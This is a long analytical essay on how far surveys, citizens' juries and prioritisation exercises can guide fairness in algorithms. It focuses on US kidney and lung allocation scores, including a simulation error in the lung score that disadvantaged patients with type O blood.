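Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants made 60 such choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices appeared in every session. The researchers changed the order of the patients and of the facts about them to make repeated pairs harder to recognise.

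In one of the contested pairs, patient A would gain 25 years of life, has two elderly dependents, has waited five years and could work ten hours a week after the transplant. Patient B would gain 20 years, has one elderly dependent, has waited seven years and could work 30 hours. A is of normal weight and B is overweight. Participants chose A 63% of the time.

Some of the same researchers, with others, repeated the exercise with more people and fewer sessions (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025, *Moral Change or Noise?*). They described each patient by eight facts, including past violent crimes and the chance of rejecting the kidney.

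| | Boerstler, first study | Boerstler, second study | Keswani |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 19 | 52 | 404 |
| Sessions | Up to 10 | Up to 10 | 3 to 5 |
| Answers that differed from the person's usual choice | About 1% for easy pairs, 5–10% for harder ones | About 1% for easy pairs, 12–14% for harder ones | 6–20%, depending on the pair |

Boerstler and colleagues' own summary gives a range of 10% to 18% for contested pairs, somewhat higher than their averages for each pair. Either way, the figures understate how often a second survey would get a different answer from the same person. Suppose someone picks A 86% of the time and B 14% of the time. The chance that two of their answers differ is

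2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 24%.

Some participants were much steadier than others, which lowers the average rate of changed answers. Judging from the published means and standard deviations, about one person in five would change their answer if asked twice about a contested pair from the second study.

Carelessness does not explain this well. In the second study, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one pair. They also had to confirm every choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. The number of facts to compare did not explain it either, because people still gave the same answer 99% of the time for one pair that differed in five respects.

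The best explanation is that people wavered when the two patients seemed about equally deserving. Boerstler and colleagues used a logit model to estimate how much weight each person gave each fact, then added up the weights to give each patient a priority score. The closer the two scores were, the less consistent the person's answers (the correlation between the gap in scores and consistency was 0.43 for contested pairs). People therefore changed their minds most about close cases, where a survey would be most useful.

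The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the predictions. In the second study, models for two sessions of the same person picked the same patient in 80% of possible pairs, and models for two different people did so in 73%. A person's answers on one day therefore predicted their answers on another day only slightly better than a stranger's answers would. Some of the disagreement comes from fitting models to so few answers, since even a simulated participant who always applied one fixed rule reached only 89% agreement between sessions. The comparison between people used models fitted to all their sessions, which probably raised the 73% figure.

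### Reflection or fatigue

It matters why people change their answers, because a hospital would want to use a judgement reached after reflection and ignore one that came from tiredness. Keswani and colleagues tried to tell these apart by measuring how consistently each person answered repeated pairs and how much the model of that person's choices changed between sessions. They split the participants at the middle on each measure.

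The 147 participants who had both more consistent answers and a more stable model of their choices relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what they cared about, or they may have been saving effort. The 153 who were less steady on both measures kept using many facts but changed the weights they gave them. They may have judged each case afresh or answered partly at random. Another 55 gave inconsistent answers even though the model of their choices hardly changed. These counts can't be used to estimate how common instability is, because the researchers split participants at the median on each measure, which meant that about half would be classed as unstable on each.

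Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell from choices alone why a person changed their mind, and need people's reasons too. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) describes interviews designed to collect those reasons. Participants imagined being community members on a hospital committee writing rules for kidney allocation, and explained their reasoning as they chose between the two patients in each of three pairs.

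The true rate of change may be higher than the table shows. Of the 1,410 people who took part in Keswani and colleagues' study, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. Those who dropped out were probably less committed and may have answered less consistently. Also, the longest gap was about two weeks, and people's views could change more over a year.

### What wavering does to a survey

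A survey can give a steady result even if the people in it do not. Suppose 70 of 100 people prefer patient A and 30 prefer patient B, but everyone gives the opposite answer 14% of the time. The survey will record about

70 × 0.86 + 30 × 0.14 = 64

votes for A. The majority is on the right side but looks smaller than it is. If the researchers repeated the survey, they would get roughly 64 again, because the changes in each direction would mostly cancel out.

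This reassurance applies only to large samples in which people waver at random. If people all drift the same way, for instance by paying less attention to dependents as they tire, the total will drift too. In a group of ten dialysis patients split six to four, the result would reverse if two people in the majority switched sides. Wavering also weakens any comparison between types of respondent, since part of each person's answer is chance.

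Instability causes more trouble for a tool that learns from individual answers. Keswani and colleagues trained a model on some of each person's choices and tested it on other choices by the same person. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. A system built this way would represent the more stable participants better, whether or not they had thought harder about their answers.

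Neither team repeated a question about whether a tool was fair. People might answer such a question more consistently than they choose between two patients, because their answers could reflect general attitudes to hospitals or computers, which change slowly. In that case, consistent answers would not show that they had judged the tool.

### Politics, experience and online panels

Even careful and stable answers depend on who gives them. Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2022), in *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, asked 329 Americans on Prolific how fair it was for a bail algorithm to use each of eight facts about a defendant. They compared the answers with the respondents' age, education, gender, race, politics and experience of the courts.

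Politics was the only one of these that predicted ratings across all eight facts. The average rating rose by 0.24 points out of 7 with each step on a five-step scale from very liberal to very conservative, or almost a full point from one end to the other. Mourali and colleagues had found a similar political divide over how much accuracy to give up for equality. Although conservatives in the bail survey gave higher ratings overall, they ranked the eight facts in nearly the same order as liberals did. Both groups considered the current charge fairer to use than race.

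People who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of some facts lower than other respondents did, by 0.8 points for juvenile felonies and 0.7 points for juvenile misdemeanours. Only about 48 respondents had been to a hearing, so the exact size of these differences is uncertain. Knowing about the algorithm, working in law and serving on a jury made no detectable difference, but only about 22 people had heard of the algorithm, and the survey could have missed a moderate effect.

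If medicine works the same way, the relevant experience would be something like being on dialysis or waiting for an organ. A general survey will include few people with such experience, and an online survey may include even fewer.

| | Bail survey | US population |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 55 or over | 11% | 28% |
| Black | 6% | 12% |
| Hispanic | 8% | 18% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 61% | 30% |
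| Liberal or Democrat | 51% | 33% |

The sample leaned left even though Grgić-Hlača and colleagues had recruited extra conservatives. With a difference of 0.24 points per step, matching the country's politics would raise the average rating by only about 0.1 points out of 7. Researchers can correct this kind of imbalance by giving more weight to people from under-represented groups, but they cannot give weight to patients who are missing from the sample altogether. The survey of the kidney-offer tool included very few older people.

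Kern and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using the German Internet Panel, which recruits people at random from the population. In the first two rounds of recruitment, the panel's organisers gave a computer or tablet to those who needed one. Ratings differed little between men and women, or between older and younger people, in most settings. But people who rated one scenario as fair tended to rate the others as fair too. About half of the variation that the scenarios did not explain came from some respondents giving higher ratings than others across all four scenarios.

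### Fair, acceptable or well supervised

A rating that depends so much on the respondent may not measure fairness. Kern and colleagues could check this because they asked, for each scenario, both how fair it was to decide in this way and how acceptable it was. They expected some people's two answers to differ, since a person might think that a system produces unfair results but accept it because it is efficient and open about how it works.

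Few people made that distinction. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.907, and the same features of the scenarios raised or lowered both. Kern and colleagues suggest that both questions may measure a general sense that the system is "okay". They also cannot rule out that some people gave the same answer twice to save effort, which would have been easy because the questions came one after the other and used the same four-point scale.

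None of the scenarios was medical, and none gave people a strong reason to separate fairness from acceptability. A better test would describe a tool that saves the most lives but makes more mistakes about one group. Someone who distinguishes the two ideas could call that tool acceptable but unfair. Until researchers run such a test, it is safer to read a high fairness rating as general approval than as support for a fairness rule.

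Respondents' own explanations support this. Szafran and Bach analysed 3,697 written answers from the same panel on why people had rated a system as fair or unfair. They sorted the answers into 23 categories under four themes: the human element in decisions, shortcomings of the data, the social impact of AI, and the properties of AI. Many of these concerns, such as whether a person makes the final decision, have nothing to do with differences between groups, so an audit of error rates would not address them.

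People's judgements of fairness in health care may partly reflect their confidence in doctors. *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare* (Westerbeek, de León and van Weert, 2026) analysed a survey of 3,915 people from a randomly selected Dutch panel. Respondents gave an average rating of 3.1 out of 7 to the statement that more automated decision-making in health care "will be fairer". The researchers fitted a structural equation model, which estimates several related regressions at once, to see which attitudes and habits were associated with this rating.

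The strongest predictor of fairness ratings was confidence that physicians can tell content made by AI from content made by people. The relationship was weak, with a standardised effect of 0.115. Someone whose confidence was 1.55 points above average on the seven-point scale would rate fairness about 0.17 points higher. Familiarity with AI and the use of chatbots for health questions had slightly smaller effects.

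Westerbeek and colleagues infer that trust in health professionals affects perceived fairness more than trust in the technology does. The survey question measures that trust only indirectly, since a doctor could be good at spotting chatbot-written text but bad at noticing a wrong risk score. The survey also ran only once, so it cannot show whether confidence in doctors makes people see automation as fairer. People who are optimistic about medicine might rate both highly. Still, the fairness question did not mention groups of patients, and respondents had no particular tool to judge, so they had little to go on except general attitudes like these.

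### Guiding people through the choice

Guidance might help if people answer from general attitudes because they know too little. Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026), in *Utility on the brain*, tested this at a laboratory in Zurich with 109 people who had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Participants read about an employment agency that uses a model to choose which job seekers receive coaching, and saw how often the model was right and wrong about Black and white job seekers.

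Half of the participants chose directly between four ways to check whether the model was fair. The other half answered two questions. The first was who benefits from the model: everyone who gets coaching, only those who get coaching and then find a job, or everyone the model is right about. The second was whether the comparison should include all job seekers or only those whom coaching would help to find work. Their answers determined which of the same four checks they ended up with.

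The number of people who chose each one can be worked out from the published totals:

| What the check compares between groups | No guidance (54 people) | Guidance (55 people) | Expected if guided people answered at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of predictions that are right | 35% | 11% | 17% |
| Share who get coaching (independence) | 26% | 15% | 17% |
| Share who get coaching, among those it would help (part of separation) | 31% | 56% | 50% |
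| Share who get coaching and find a job | 7% | 18% | 17% |

Guidance clearly changed the choices, but the last column suggests that the guided group may have answered at random. Three of the six possible combinations of answers led to the same check, the one from the separation family, so random answers would have led to it half the time. The guided group's choices did not differ significantly from what random answers would produce. Kandul and colleagues instead take the change as evidence that guidance helps lay people make more informed decisions.

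The researchers acknowledge that the choices could reflect either indifference or strong preferences that were evenly divided. In either case, the structure of the questions is enough to explain why support for part of separation rose from 31% to 56%. To rule this out, the researchers could give another group two questions whose answers lead to each check equally often.

Fairness ratings in the experiment also differed widely depending on which check participants chose. All of them had seen the same decisions by the same model, and each worked out the figures for their chosen check before rating the decisions. Those who compared accuracy found a gap of 5 percentage points (77% against 72%) and rated the decisions 4.2 out of 7 for fairness. Those who compared the share who got coaching and found a job found a gap of 23 points and gave a rating of 2.5. Because participants chose their own checks,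 the two groups may have differed in other ways. But the results suggest that a developer could get a better rating by showing people the accuracy figures.

### Workshops on five algorithms

In a study led from Oxford, Webb, Davoust and colleagues gave people plainer options and more room to explain themselves. *A Responsive Engagement Approach to Promote the Development of ‘Fairer’ Algorithms* described five ways to allocate 48 course places to 48 university students. One gave the best students first choice, another maximised students' total satisfaction, and a third made the least satisfied student as satisfied as possible. The other two combined these aims with students' grades. Charts showed how many students would be happy or unhappy with the result.

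In a study by Webb and colleagues, 72 people answered an online questionnaire and another 34 took part in three discussion groups in Austria and Britain. The participants understood the options well, and the researchers found fewer than five comments that suggested a misunderstanding, a much better result than Saha and colleagues had. One reason is probably that the participants were postgraduate students and professionals, and only about a fifth had non-technical backgrounds. The test was also easier, since a person can write a sensible comment about an algorithm without being able to answer nine questions about it.

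The two algorithms that protected the worst-off student received 77% of the choices, and the two that put total satisfaction first received 17%. Participants were divided over whether good grades should earn priority, and long discussions did not bring them closer to agreement. People who disagreed usually had different ideas of what fairness meant or what the situation required.

Participants' views changed more when the situation changed. In a second scenario, medical students were competing for specialisms that would determine much of their careers, and participants shifted towards giving priority to high performers. Webb and colleagues attribute the shift to the change in context. But people in the discussion groups had already talked about the first scenario before they answered the second, so the discussion could have contributed. Nobody voted again on the first scenario after discussing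 it, so the study did not directly test whether discussion changed anyone's mind.

### Citizens' juries on medical AI

A citizens' jury takes deliberation further by giving a small group, chosen to resemble the population, evidence and time before asking for recommendations. *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* (Carter, Aquino and colleagues, 2024) reports on a jury that considered under which circumstances, "if any", Australian health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. Organisers sent random invitations, then selected thirty jurors to match the population by gender, age, ancestry, education and place of residence. The jury supported clinical uses of AI as long as strong governance was in place.

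In Ireland, 24 people met between September and December 2024 and made 25 recommendations about AI in health care, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). They wanted strong laws and regulation, and thought AI "should always work alongside humans".

Jurors also think of problems that surveys tend to leave out. *Assessing the Quality of Community Jury Deliberations* compares juries that met online and in person to discuss health interventions. Both juries considered how their recommendations would affect different groups of people. One online juror worried that programmers might build an AI system that did not represent the whole population, so its results would leave some people out. Expert auditors look for a similar problem, and the juror thought of it without seeing any error rates. The in-person jury had less time for such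 questions because it spent part of the session debating what the first question meant.

It is harder to tell whether deliberation changed the Australian and Irish jurors' views. Both juries approved of AI with human involvement or oversight, but so did the German respondents to Kern and colleagues' survey, who had heard no evidence and had no discussion. The juries' recommendations may therefore be what most people would have said before deliberating.

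The organisers' framing could also explain some of the results. Asking under what circumstances a health system should use AI invites conditional approval. According to the *Supplementary methods and results* to the Australian study, jurors learned in their introduction that AI is already widely used in everyday life and can help health workers. An equally accurate introduction could have begun with the American algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs. The Irish jury's organiser, IPPOSI, is a platform for patient organisations, science and industry, so some of its members may have an interest in the answer.

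Questions can also be framed as a trade-off. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, held two citizens' juries on how to balance accurate decisions against decisions that people can understand. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* reports survey experiments on the same question. Respondents were told that a more accurate AI is often less explainable in practice. Respondents who accept that premise can only say how much accuracy they would give up for explainability, or the reverse. Their answers don't apply to a tool that is both accurate and easy to explain, or to one that is neither.

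Organisers can document these choices so that others can judge them. *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods* presents a tool for assessing how rigorous a citizens' jury was. Its developers piloted the tool on the Australian jury, which they had run themselves, so an outside team would need to repeat the assessment.

To measure what deliberation changes, organisers would need to ask jurors the same questions before and after it. But some answers would change even without deliberation. If jurors were as changeable as the people who chose between kidney patients, about five of 24 would answer a close question differently the second time. Organisers would therefore also need a comparison group that answered twice without hearing evidence or discussing the questions. To test how much framing matters, they could give two juries the same question with different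 introductions, one opening with the benefits of AI and the other with its failures.

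## Public participation in designing organ allocation scores

The citizens' juries gave general, nonbinding advice about medical AI. But in American organ allocation, patients and members of the public have helped shape the rules that rank people for transplants. They took part in a long redesign of the kidney system and later in exercises to set priorities for new kidney and lung scores. The lung score then harmed patients with type O blood because of a factual mistake unrelated to anyone's priorities.

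### The kidney system, 2003 to 2014

UNOS, the non-profit behind the kidney-offer tool, maintained the system that ranked patients when a kidney became available. David Robinson, a co-founder of a non-profit that promotes justice in digital technology, studied how UNOS rewrote the ranking, and Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) summarises his talk about it. The old system sometimes gave a young donor's kidney to an older patient with a low life expectancy. It also gave older donors' kidneys to young patients, who often needed another transplant later.

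UNOS began the rewrite in 2003 and held several public debates. At first it aimed to maximise the years of life patients gained from transplants. A 2008 proposal would have done this by giving younger patients priority in all cases, the opposite of what the UK liver score did.

The next plan, the "20/80 proposal", would have given older patients better access. The youngest 20% of kidneys would go to the youngest 20% of recipients. For the other 80%, donor and recipient could be no more than 15 years apart. The federal government objected that a federally funded programme could not use age so explicitly without violating the Age Discrimination Act.

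A patient with polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition that slowly destroys the kidneys, objected for another reason. The patient had kept their kidneys working for longer through healthy habits, and would now rank lower because they were older. If one sibling with the disease needs a transplant at 45 and another, after years of careful living, needs one at 60, a rule that favours younger patients penalises the second sibling for taking care of their health. A fairness rating could not have conveyed this argument, and an audit of the proposal's effects by age would not have produced it.

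The system that took effect in late 2014 dropped the 15-year rule. It still gives patients with the longest predicted survival priority for the best fifth of kidneys, while waiting time counts for much more in allocating the rest. Stanford HAI's summary states that the youngest fifth of organs are allocated by waiting time, which appears to be a mistake. The legal objection led to the removal of the explicit age limits, but age still influences who gets the best kidneys because predicted survival depends heavily on it.

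It is hard to tell how much the public changed the plan. Robinson thinks public input helped people agree on a fair process, but also that legal and political authorities limit what it can achieve. The patient and the government objected to the same feature, and the government could have blocked the plan on its own. Robinson's evidence came from documents and interviews with ten experts, including the surgeon who chaired the committee. People who ran a process may remember it as more open than people whose objections failed do.

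Participants in the debates also missed a large source of unfairness. Kidneys went first to patients in the donor's local territory, and waiting times could differ twentyfold between territories. Wealthy patients could join waiting lists in several places. Robinson found that arguments about equity between patients took precedence and that fewer people paid attention to the territorial boundaries.

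The public had mostly discussed the proposals it was shown. The boundaries between allocation territories became a major issue only in 2017, when Miriam Holman, a New York resident who urgently needed a lung transplant, sued UNOS. A lung from just across the border in New Jersey would have gone first to a New Jersey resident, even one who needed it less. UNOS then replaced the territories with circles around each donor hospital.

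### Turning comparisons into weights

Circles have edges too, and a patient just outside one could rank below a much healthier patient just inside. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules, therefore decided to replace such categories with a single score for each patient. It calls this approach continuous distribution. The score is

score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …,

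where each r is a rating from 0 to 1 for one attribute, such as medical urgency, and each w is the weight of that attribute. The weights add up to 100.

To help choose the weights, the OPTN used the analytic hierarchy process, a method the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed. Participants compare two attributes at a time and rate how much more important one is, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Suppose someone rates urgency 3 against waiting time and 5 against being near the donor hospital, and rates waiting time 2 against nearness. The reverse comparisons are the reciprocals:

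| | Urgency | Waiting time | Nearness | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.47 | 0.65 |
| Waiting time | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| Nearness | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.12 |

The geometric mean for urgency is the cube root of 1 × 3 × 5, or 2.47. The three means add up to 3.80, and dividing each by this total gives the weights. Saaty's own method uses a matrix calculation that gives almost the same result here.

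These answers are slightly inconsistent. If urgency matters three times as much as waiting time, and waiting time twice as much as nearness, urgency should matter six times as much as nearness, but the person said five. The method produces compromise weights from inconsistent answers, even when the contradiction is serious. If the same person had rated nearness five times as important as urgency, their answers would have been circular, but the calculation would still have given weights of 0.27, 0.28 and 0.44. Analysts therefore need to check the answers for consistency before using the weights.

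The numbers may also imply more than participants intend. On the OPTN's scale, a 3 stood for a "moderate" preference, but someone who moderately prefers to help the more urgent patient has not necessarily decided that urgency deserves three times the weight.

### The 2022 kidney exercise

The OPTN ran this exercise for kidneys between January and March 2022. Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*, reports that 431 people took part. Of these, 65% worked in transplant hospitals, 10% were patients or their relatives, and 1% were members of the general public or others. Most of the rest worked elsewhere in transplantation. Most of the patients and relatives were transplant recipients or recipients' family members, so people still waiting for a kidney had few representatives.

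Larkin warns the kidney committee that "this is not a public opinion survey" and that the overall results lean towards the views of hospital staff, so Larkin also gives a version in which each of six groups counts equally. That version has a different problem, because each of the roughly four participants in the general public group counted about 70 times as much as each of the roughly 280 hospital workers.

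Participants compared eight attributes in pairs, for a total of 28 comparisons. On average across the groups, medical urgency ranked first and efficient placement (a short distance between donor and patient) ranked last. The groups gave the attributes noticeably different weights.

Most people with kidney failure can stay alive on dialysis, so "medical urgency" in this exercise meant that doctors could no longer connect the patient to a dialysis machine. One participant called it a "no brainer" to put such a patient ahead of someone who had waited 10 to 15 years, and noted that these cases are rare. A high rank for urgency would therefore affect few patients directly. Another participant opposed using urgency at all because programmes could game it.

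Participants also found some pairs hard to separate. When asked to choose between a child and a patient whose predicted survival matched an excellent kidney, two objected that the child would probably survive a long time too. Others wanted facts the question left out, such as whether the patient's own behaviour had made the case urgent. One participant thought a previous living donor should win "every time", because that person had given away their spare kidney to help someone else. The weights don't include these reasons, and Larkin asked the committee to read the comments alongside the ratings.

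The answers have not yet changed who gets a kidney. In July 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, halted work on the new kidney score. According to OPTN (2025), HRSA wanted the network to first address allocation out of sequence, in which organs go to patients outside the official order. One committee member was disappointed and thought both projects could continue at the same time.

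The pause applied until further notice. OPTN (2025) reported in November that the kidney committee planned smaller changes for early 2026, such as updating what programmes must teach patients. The categories that the new score was meant to replace therefore remain in use.

### Priorities for the lung score

*Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise* (Alcorn, 2020) describes a similar exercise for the lung score. Of its 196 participants, 44% worked in transplant hospitals and 31% were patients or their relatives. The OPTN made a special effort to reach patients. Excluding people who returned to finish later, participants spent an average of eight minutes on 16 comparisons, or 30 seconds on each.

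The groups agreed on some priorities. All of them ranked access for children in the top half of the six attributes, and most put efficient placement near the bottom. They disagreed more about the others:

- Hospital professionals were the only group to rank medical urgency first.
- Staff of the organisations that recover organs from donors put previous living donors first. Every other group ranked them last or second to last.
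- When choosing only between urgency and survival after a transplant, the general public gave survival 64% of the weight. Hospital professionals gave it 44%, and the existing lung score gave it 33%.

The lung committee also completed the exercise. The table shows its answers and those of the participants, with each group counting equally, alongside the weights in the score that took effect in March 2023.

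| Attribute | Participants, 2020 | Lung committee, 2020 | Score, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency (survival on the waiting list) | 18% | 27% | 25% |
| Survival after transplant | 19% | 10% | 25% |
| Biology that makes matching difficult | 18% | 10% | 15% |
| Under 18 | 22% | 26% | 20% |
| Previous living donor | 11% | 9% | 5% |
| Efficient placement | 10% | 9% | 10% |

The committee's published figures add up to only 91%. Its weight for biology was probably 19%, the only value consistent with Alcorn's report that the committee gave a total of 54% to the attributes concerned with equity.

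The final weights differ from the participants' by an average of 4 percentage points per attribute, and from the committee's by more than 5. The participants gave urgency and survival almost equal weight, as the final score does, whereas the committee had favoured urgency by nearly three to one. Some participants also thought that counting only the first year of survival after a transplant was too short, and the final score counts five years.

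This is consistent with participants having influenced the score, but it does not establish that they did. The committee also had to consider federal law and computer simulations, and it simulated both equal weights for urgency and survival and a two-to-one ratio. In any case, participants gave their views only on the weights. The committee chose the scales that convert a patient's circumstances into ratings, and one of those scales caused problems almost immediately.

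### Fewer lungs for patients with type O blood

Patients with type O blood can generally receive lungs only from type O donors, but type O lungs can go to anyone. The old system protected these patients by usually offering lungs first to people with the donor's blood type. The new score dropped this rule and gave points to patients who were compatible with fewer donors. Swanner (2023) explains in *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* that the change let very sick patients of other types get type O lungs sooner, which the committee expected to reduce deaths overall.

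Blood type had a weight of 5 out of 100. Its rating came from a steep curve,

r = (100ˣ − 1)/99,

where x is the share of donors whose blood type rules them out. For type O, x is about 0.5, so r is (10 − 1)/99 = 0.091, and the patient got 5 × 0.091 = 0.455 points. No blood type rules out more than half of donors, so nobody could get even a tenth of the points set aside for blood type.

A type A patient got 0.0455 points, 0.41 fewer than a type O patient. Patients could also get up to 25 points for predicted survival over the five years after a transplant. One extra month of predicted survival could therefore make up for a type A patient's disadvantage.

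The committee had considered giving blood type more weight but decided against it because a 2021 simulation by the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses national transplant data, predicted that type O patients would receive transplants at a higher rate under every version of the score. Giving them more points seemed likely to be unfair to patients with other blood types.

In July 2023 the committee saw the results of the first three months:

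| | Three months before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Transplants for type O patients | 308 | 276 |
| Type O share of all transplants | 45.8% | 35.4% |
| Share of type O lungs that went to type O patients | 86.3% | 67.5% |

Type O patients made up about half the waiting list in both periods. Their median wait grew longer while everyone else's grew shorter, and they had become sicker than other patients by the time they received lungs.

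The registry's staff then found that their simulation had let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type. Some of the extra transplants it predicted for type O patients would have been medically impossible. The live system screened donors correctly, so no real patient received incompatible lungs because of the error.

### The correction and its effect

The OPTN proposed a correction in August 2023 and allowed two weeks for public comment. Its board approved the change on 22 September, with an expected start date of 27 September, according to OPTN's *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (2023). Under the change, type O patients got the full 5 points and type A patients got 0.3. The blood type advantage became equivalent to about eleven months of predicted survival after a transplant, up from one month.

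OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase* reports that lung-alone transplants for type O patients rose by 11.6% in the next three months. The median distance between donor hospital and transplant programme also rose, from 379 to 417 nautical miles. It had been 193 nautical miles under the old system.

*Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer comparison, adjusted for differences in patients' health, height and transplant centre. The transplant rate for type O patients rose by 29% after the correction, with a margin of error from 13% to 47%. A large gap remained. Type O patients received transplants at 40% of the rate of comparable type A patients before the correction, and at 52% of that same pre-correction rate afterwards.

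Lyden and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the corrected points had applied from the start. Over about six and a half months, type O patients would have received 58 more transplants, and about five fewer of them would have died waiting. But about four more type A patients and perhaps one more type B patient would have died, so total deaths would have stayed the same. Several of these researchers, including Lyden, work for the registry that made the faulty simulation, though their results are unfavorable to it.

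Other estimates of the harm differ widely. According to the Chicago Tribune's *Error in new lung transplant algorithm harmed sick and dying patients* (2024), the OPTN estimated a shortfall of roughly 35 transplants in the first three months, while a University of Colorado team calculated that type O patients lost 138 transplants because of the error.

The size of the shortfall for type O patients depends on the comparison. They received 32 fewer transplants than in the previous three months, but the total number of transplants rose from about 670 to 780. If type O patients had kept their old share, they would have received about 80 more than they did. Patients can't tell from these figures whether the error delayed their own transplant.

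The American Society of Transplant Surgeons complained that the OPTN had hidden the error "in plain sight" by mentioning it midway through a report that began with successes. The OPTN replied that it had disclosed the problem properly. It refused to publish its analysis of the cause, saying that confidentiality encourages candour. Patients could learn that the simulation had ignored blood type, but not how such a basic mistake had remained until the policy was in use.

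### Sound priorities and a false prediction

The participants in 2020 judged how much priority patients should get for being biologically hard to match. They gave this factor 18% of the weight, more than it received in the final score. Nobody asked them whether a particular curve would give type O patients enough points, or whether the simulation was correct. A larger or more representative exercise would have measured the same priorities more precisely, but it would not have found the error.

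The mistake also distorted one of the experts' value judgements. The committee wanted fair access for all blood types and held back points because it believed type O patients were about to gain. With a correct forecast, the same values would probably have led it to a different score. The participants and the committee both wanted to help patients who are hard to match, but that shared aim is weak evidence that the score would help them.

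Lay people might have caught the error if they had seen a table of simulated transplants by donor and recipient blood type, which would have shown type O patients receiving type A lungs. Anyone who knew this was impossible, as many type O patients on a waiting list do, could have pointed it out without any training in statistics. These patients might also have asked why they would get less than half a point when the score set aside five points for blood type.

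### Whether patients could have raised the alarm

Patients noticed the long waits. In a comment to the OPTN quoted by the Tribune, one wrote that after five months on the list "I have not even had a dry run!", meaning a call to the hospital for a transplant that then does not go ahead. David Sperlein, a 62-year-old in Maryland with type O blood, waited anxiously through 2023, although doctors had said the score should be competitive, and received a lung in January 2024. Jeannine Sperlein, David's spouse, recalled that their medical team had seen type O patients being passed over and was pressing for a change.

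The OPTN had already proposed the correction when the first patient commented, so the comment came too late to reveal the error. Such reports are also hard to interpret. The patient added that type O had "always" felt like a disadvantage. If type O patients complained of long waits under the old system too, the OPTN could not have learned from a complaint in April 2023 that anything had changed. It would have needed to know whether complaints had become more common.

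Transplant programmes were in a better position because each sees many patients. The medical director of the University of Maryland's lung programme told the Tribune that its type O transplants had fallen by roughly half. A fall of that size at one programme can still happen by chance. A programme that usually performs ten type O transplants in three months would perform five or fewer in about one in fifteen such periods. If several programmes had reported similar falls in the same month, chance would have been an unlikely explanation.

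The OPTN heard from programmes about their growing queues at a listening session on 25 July 2023, after the three-month report. An earlier session might have prompted it to look at the national data sooner. A check after one month would probably have revealed the problem in April or May, allowing for delays in the records. American hospitals were performing about 260 lung transplants a month. At the old share, about 119 of these would have gone to type O patients, with random variation of about 8 either way, but at the new share only about 92 did.

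Patient reports would have been most useful as a reason to check the figures early. They could also have described harms that the monitoring did not measure, such as the lasting damage that the Maryland director said a longer wait can cause. For the reports to be informative, the OPTN would have to collect them regularly, record each patient's blood type and compare new reports with those from before the change.

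### More weight for distance in 2026

The OPTN has since changed the lung score in a way that conflicts with participants' priorities. In November 2025 its board raised the weight of efficient placement, which ranked last in both exercises, from 10% to 15%. It cut every other weight in proportion, so type O patients now get 4.72 points instead of 5. According to OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025), the board wanted to simplify the logistics and so reduce allocation out of sequence, which had increased since the OPTN introduced the score. The change took effect on 7 May 2026.

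The board also replaced the curves that convert distance into points, and this probably matters more than the new weight. The published formulas give the following points for two patients at different distances from the donor hospital:

| | 400 nautical miles | 1,000 nautical miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before May 2026 | 8.4 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| Since May 2026 | 12.8 | 3.8 | 9.0 |

The weight on distance rose by half, but the nearer patient's advantage in this example grew about sevenfold and is now nearly twice the full allowance for having type O blood. Participants who were asked only whether distance should count for 10% or 15% would not have known this.

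The board changed lung allocation through an emergency procedure and postponed public comment until afterwards. The Lung Transplant Foundation's *An Urgent Advocacy Update on Lung Allocation Changes* reports that the lung committee, which includes elected transplant recipients, had unanimously opposed the change. In a letter supported by 17 other patient groups, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) asked why the board had overridden its experts and argued that the problem of out-of-sequence allocation had largely resolved itself for lungs.

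Most of the comments collected on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* opposed the change. Many used the same template, so their number is better evidence of how well patient groups organised than of what patients in general think. The personal details are more informative, such as those from a person who received lungs in 1999 at a hospital four hours' drive from home and feared for patients who live far from a transplant centre.

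Another commenter, who works for a member institution of the network, at first stressed that the change would make allocation less fair, but partly changed their mind after reading other comments. They thought that giving more weight to distance might discourage programmes from letting patients become extremely ill before a transplant. They still worried that type O patients waited longer than others.

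The evidence on that last point conflicts. In the lung committee's modelling, which OPTN (2025) summarises, transplant rates for type O patients hardly differed between three possible distance scales. Waiting-list deaths rose only slightly under two of the scales and changed more noticeably under the third. But researchers at the Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University found that emphasising distance pushes hard-to-match patients, including those with type O blood, further down the list (reported in RT Magazine).

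This time the OPTN plans to give the lung committee selected figures every month, possibly including transplant rates and deaths by blood type. The emergency change expires after twelve months unless the board makes it permanent, amends it or replaces it.
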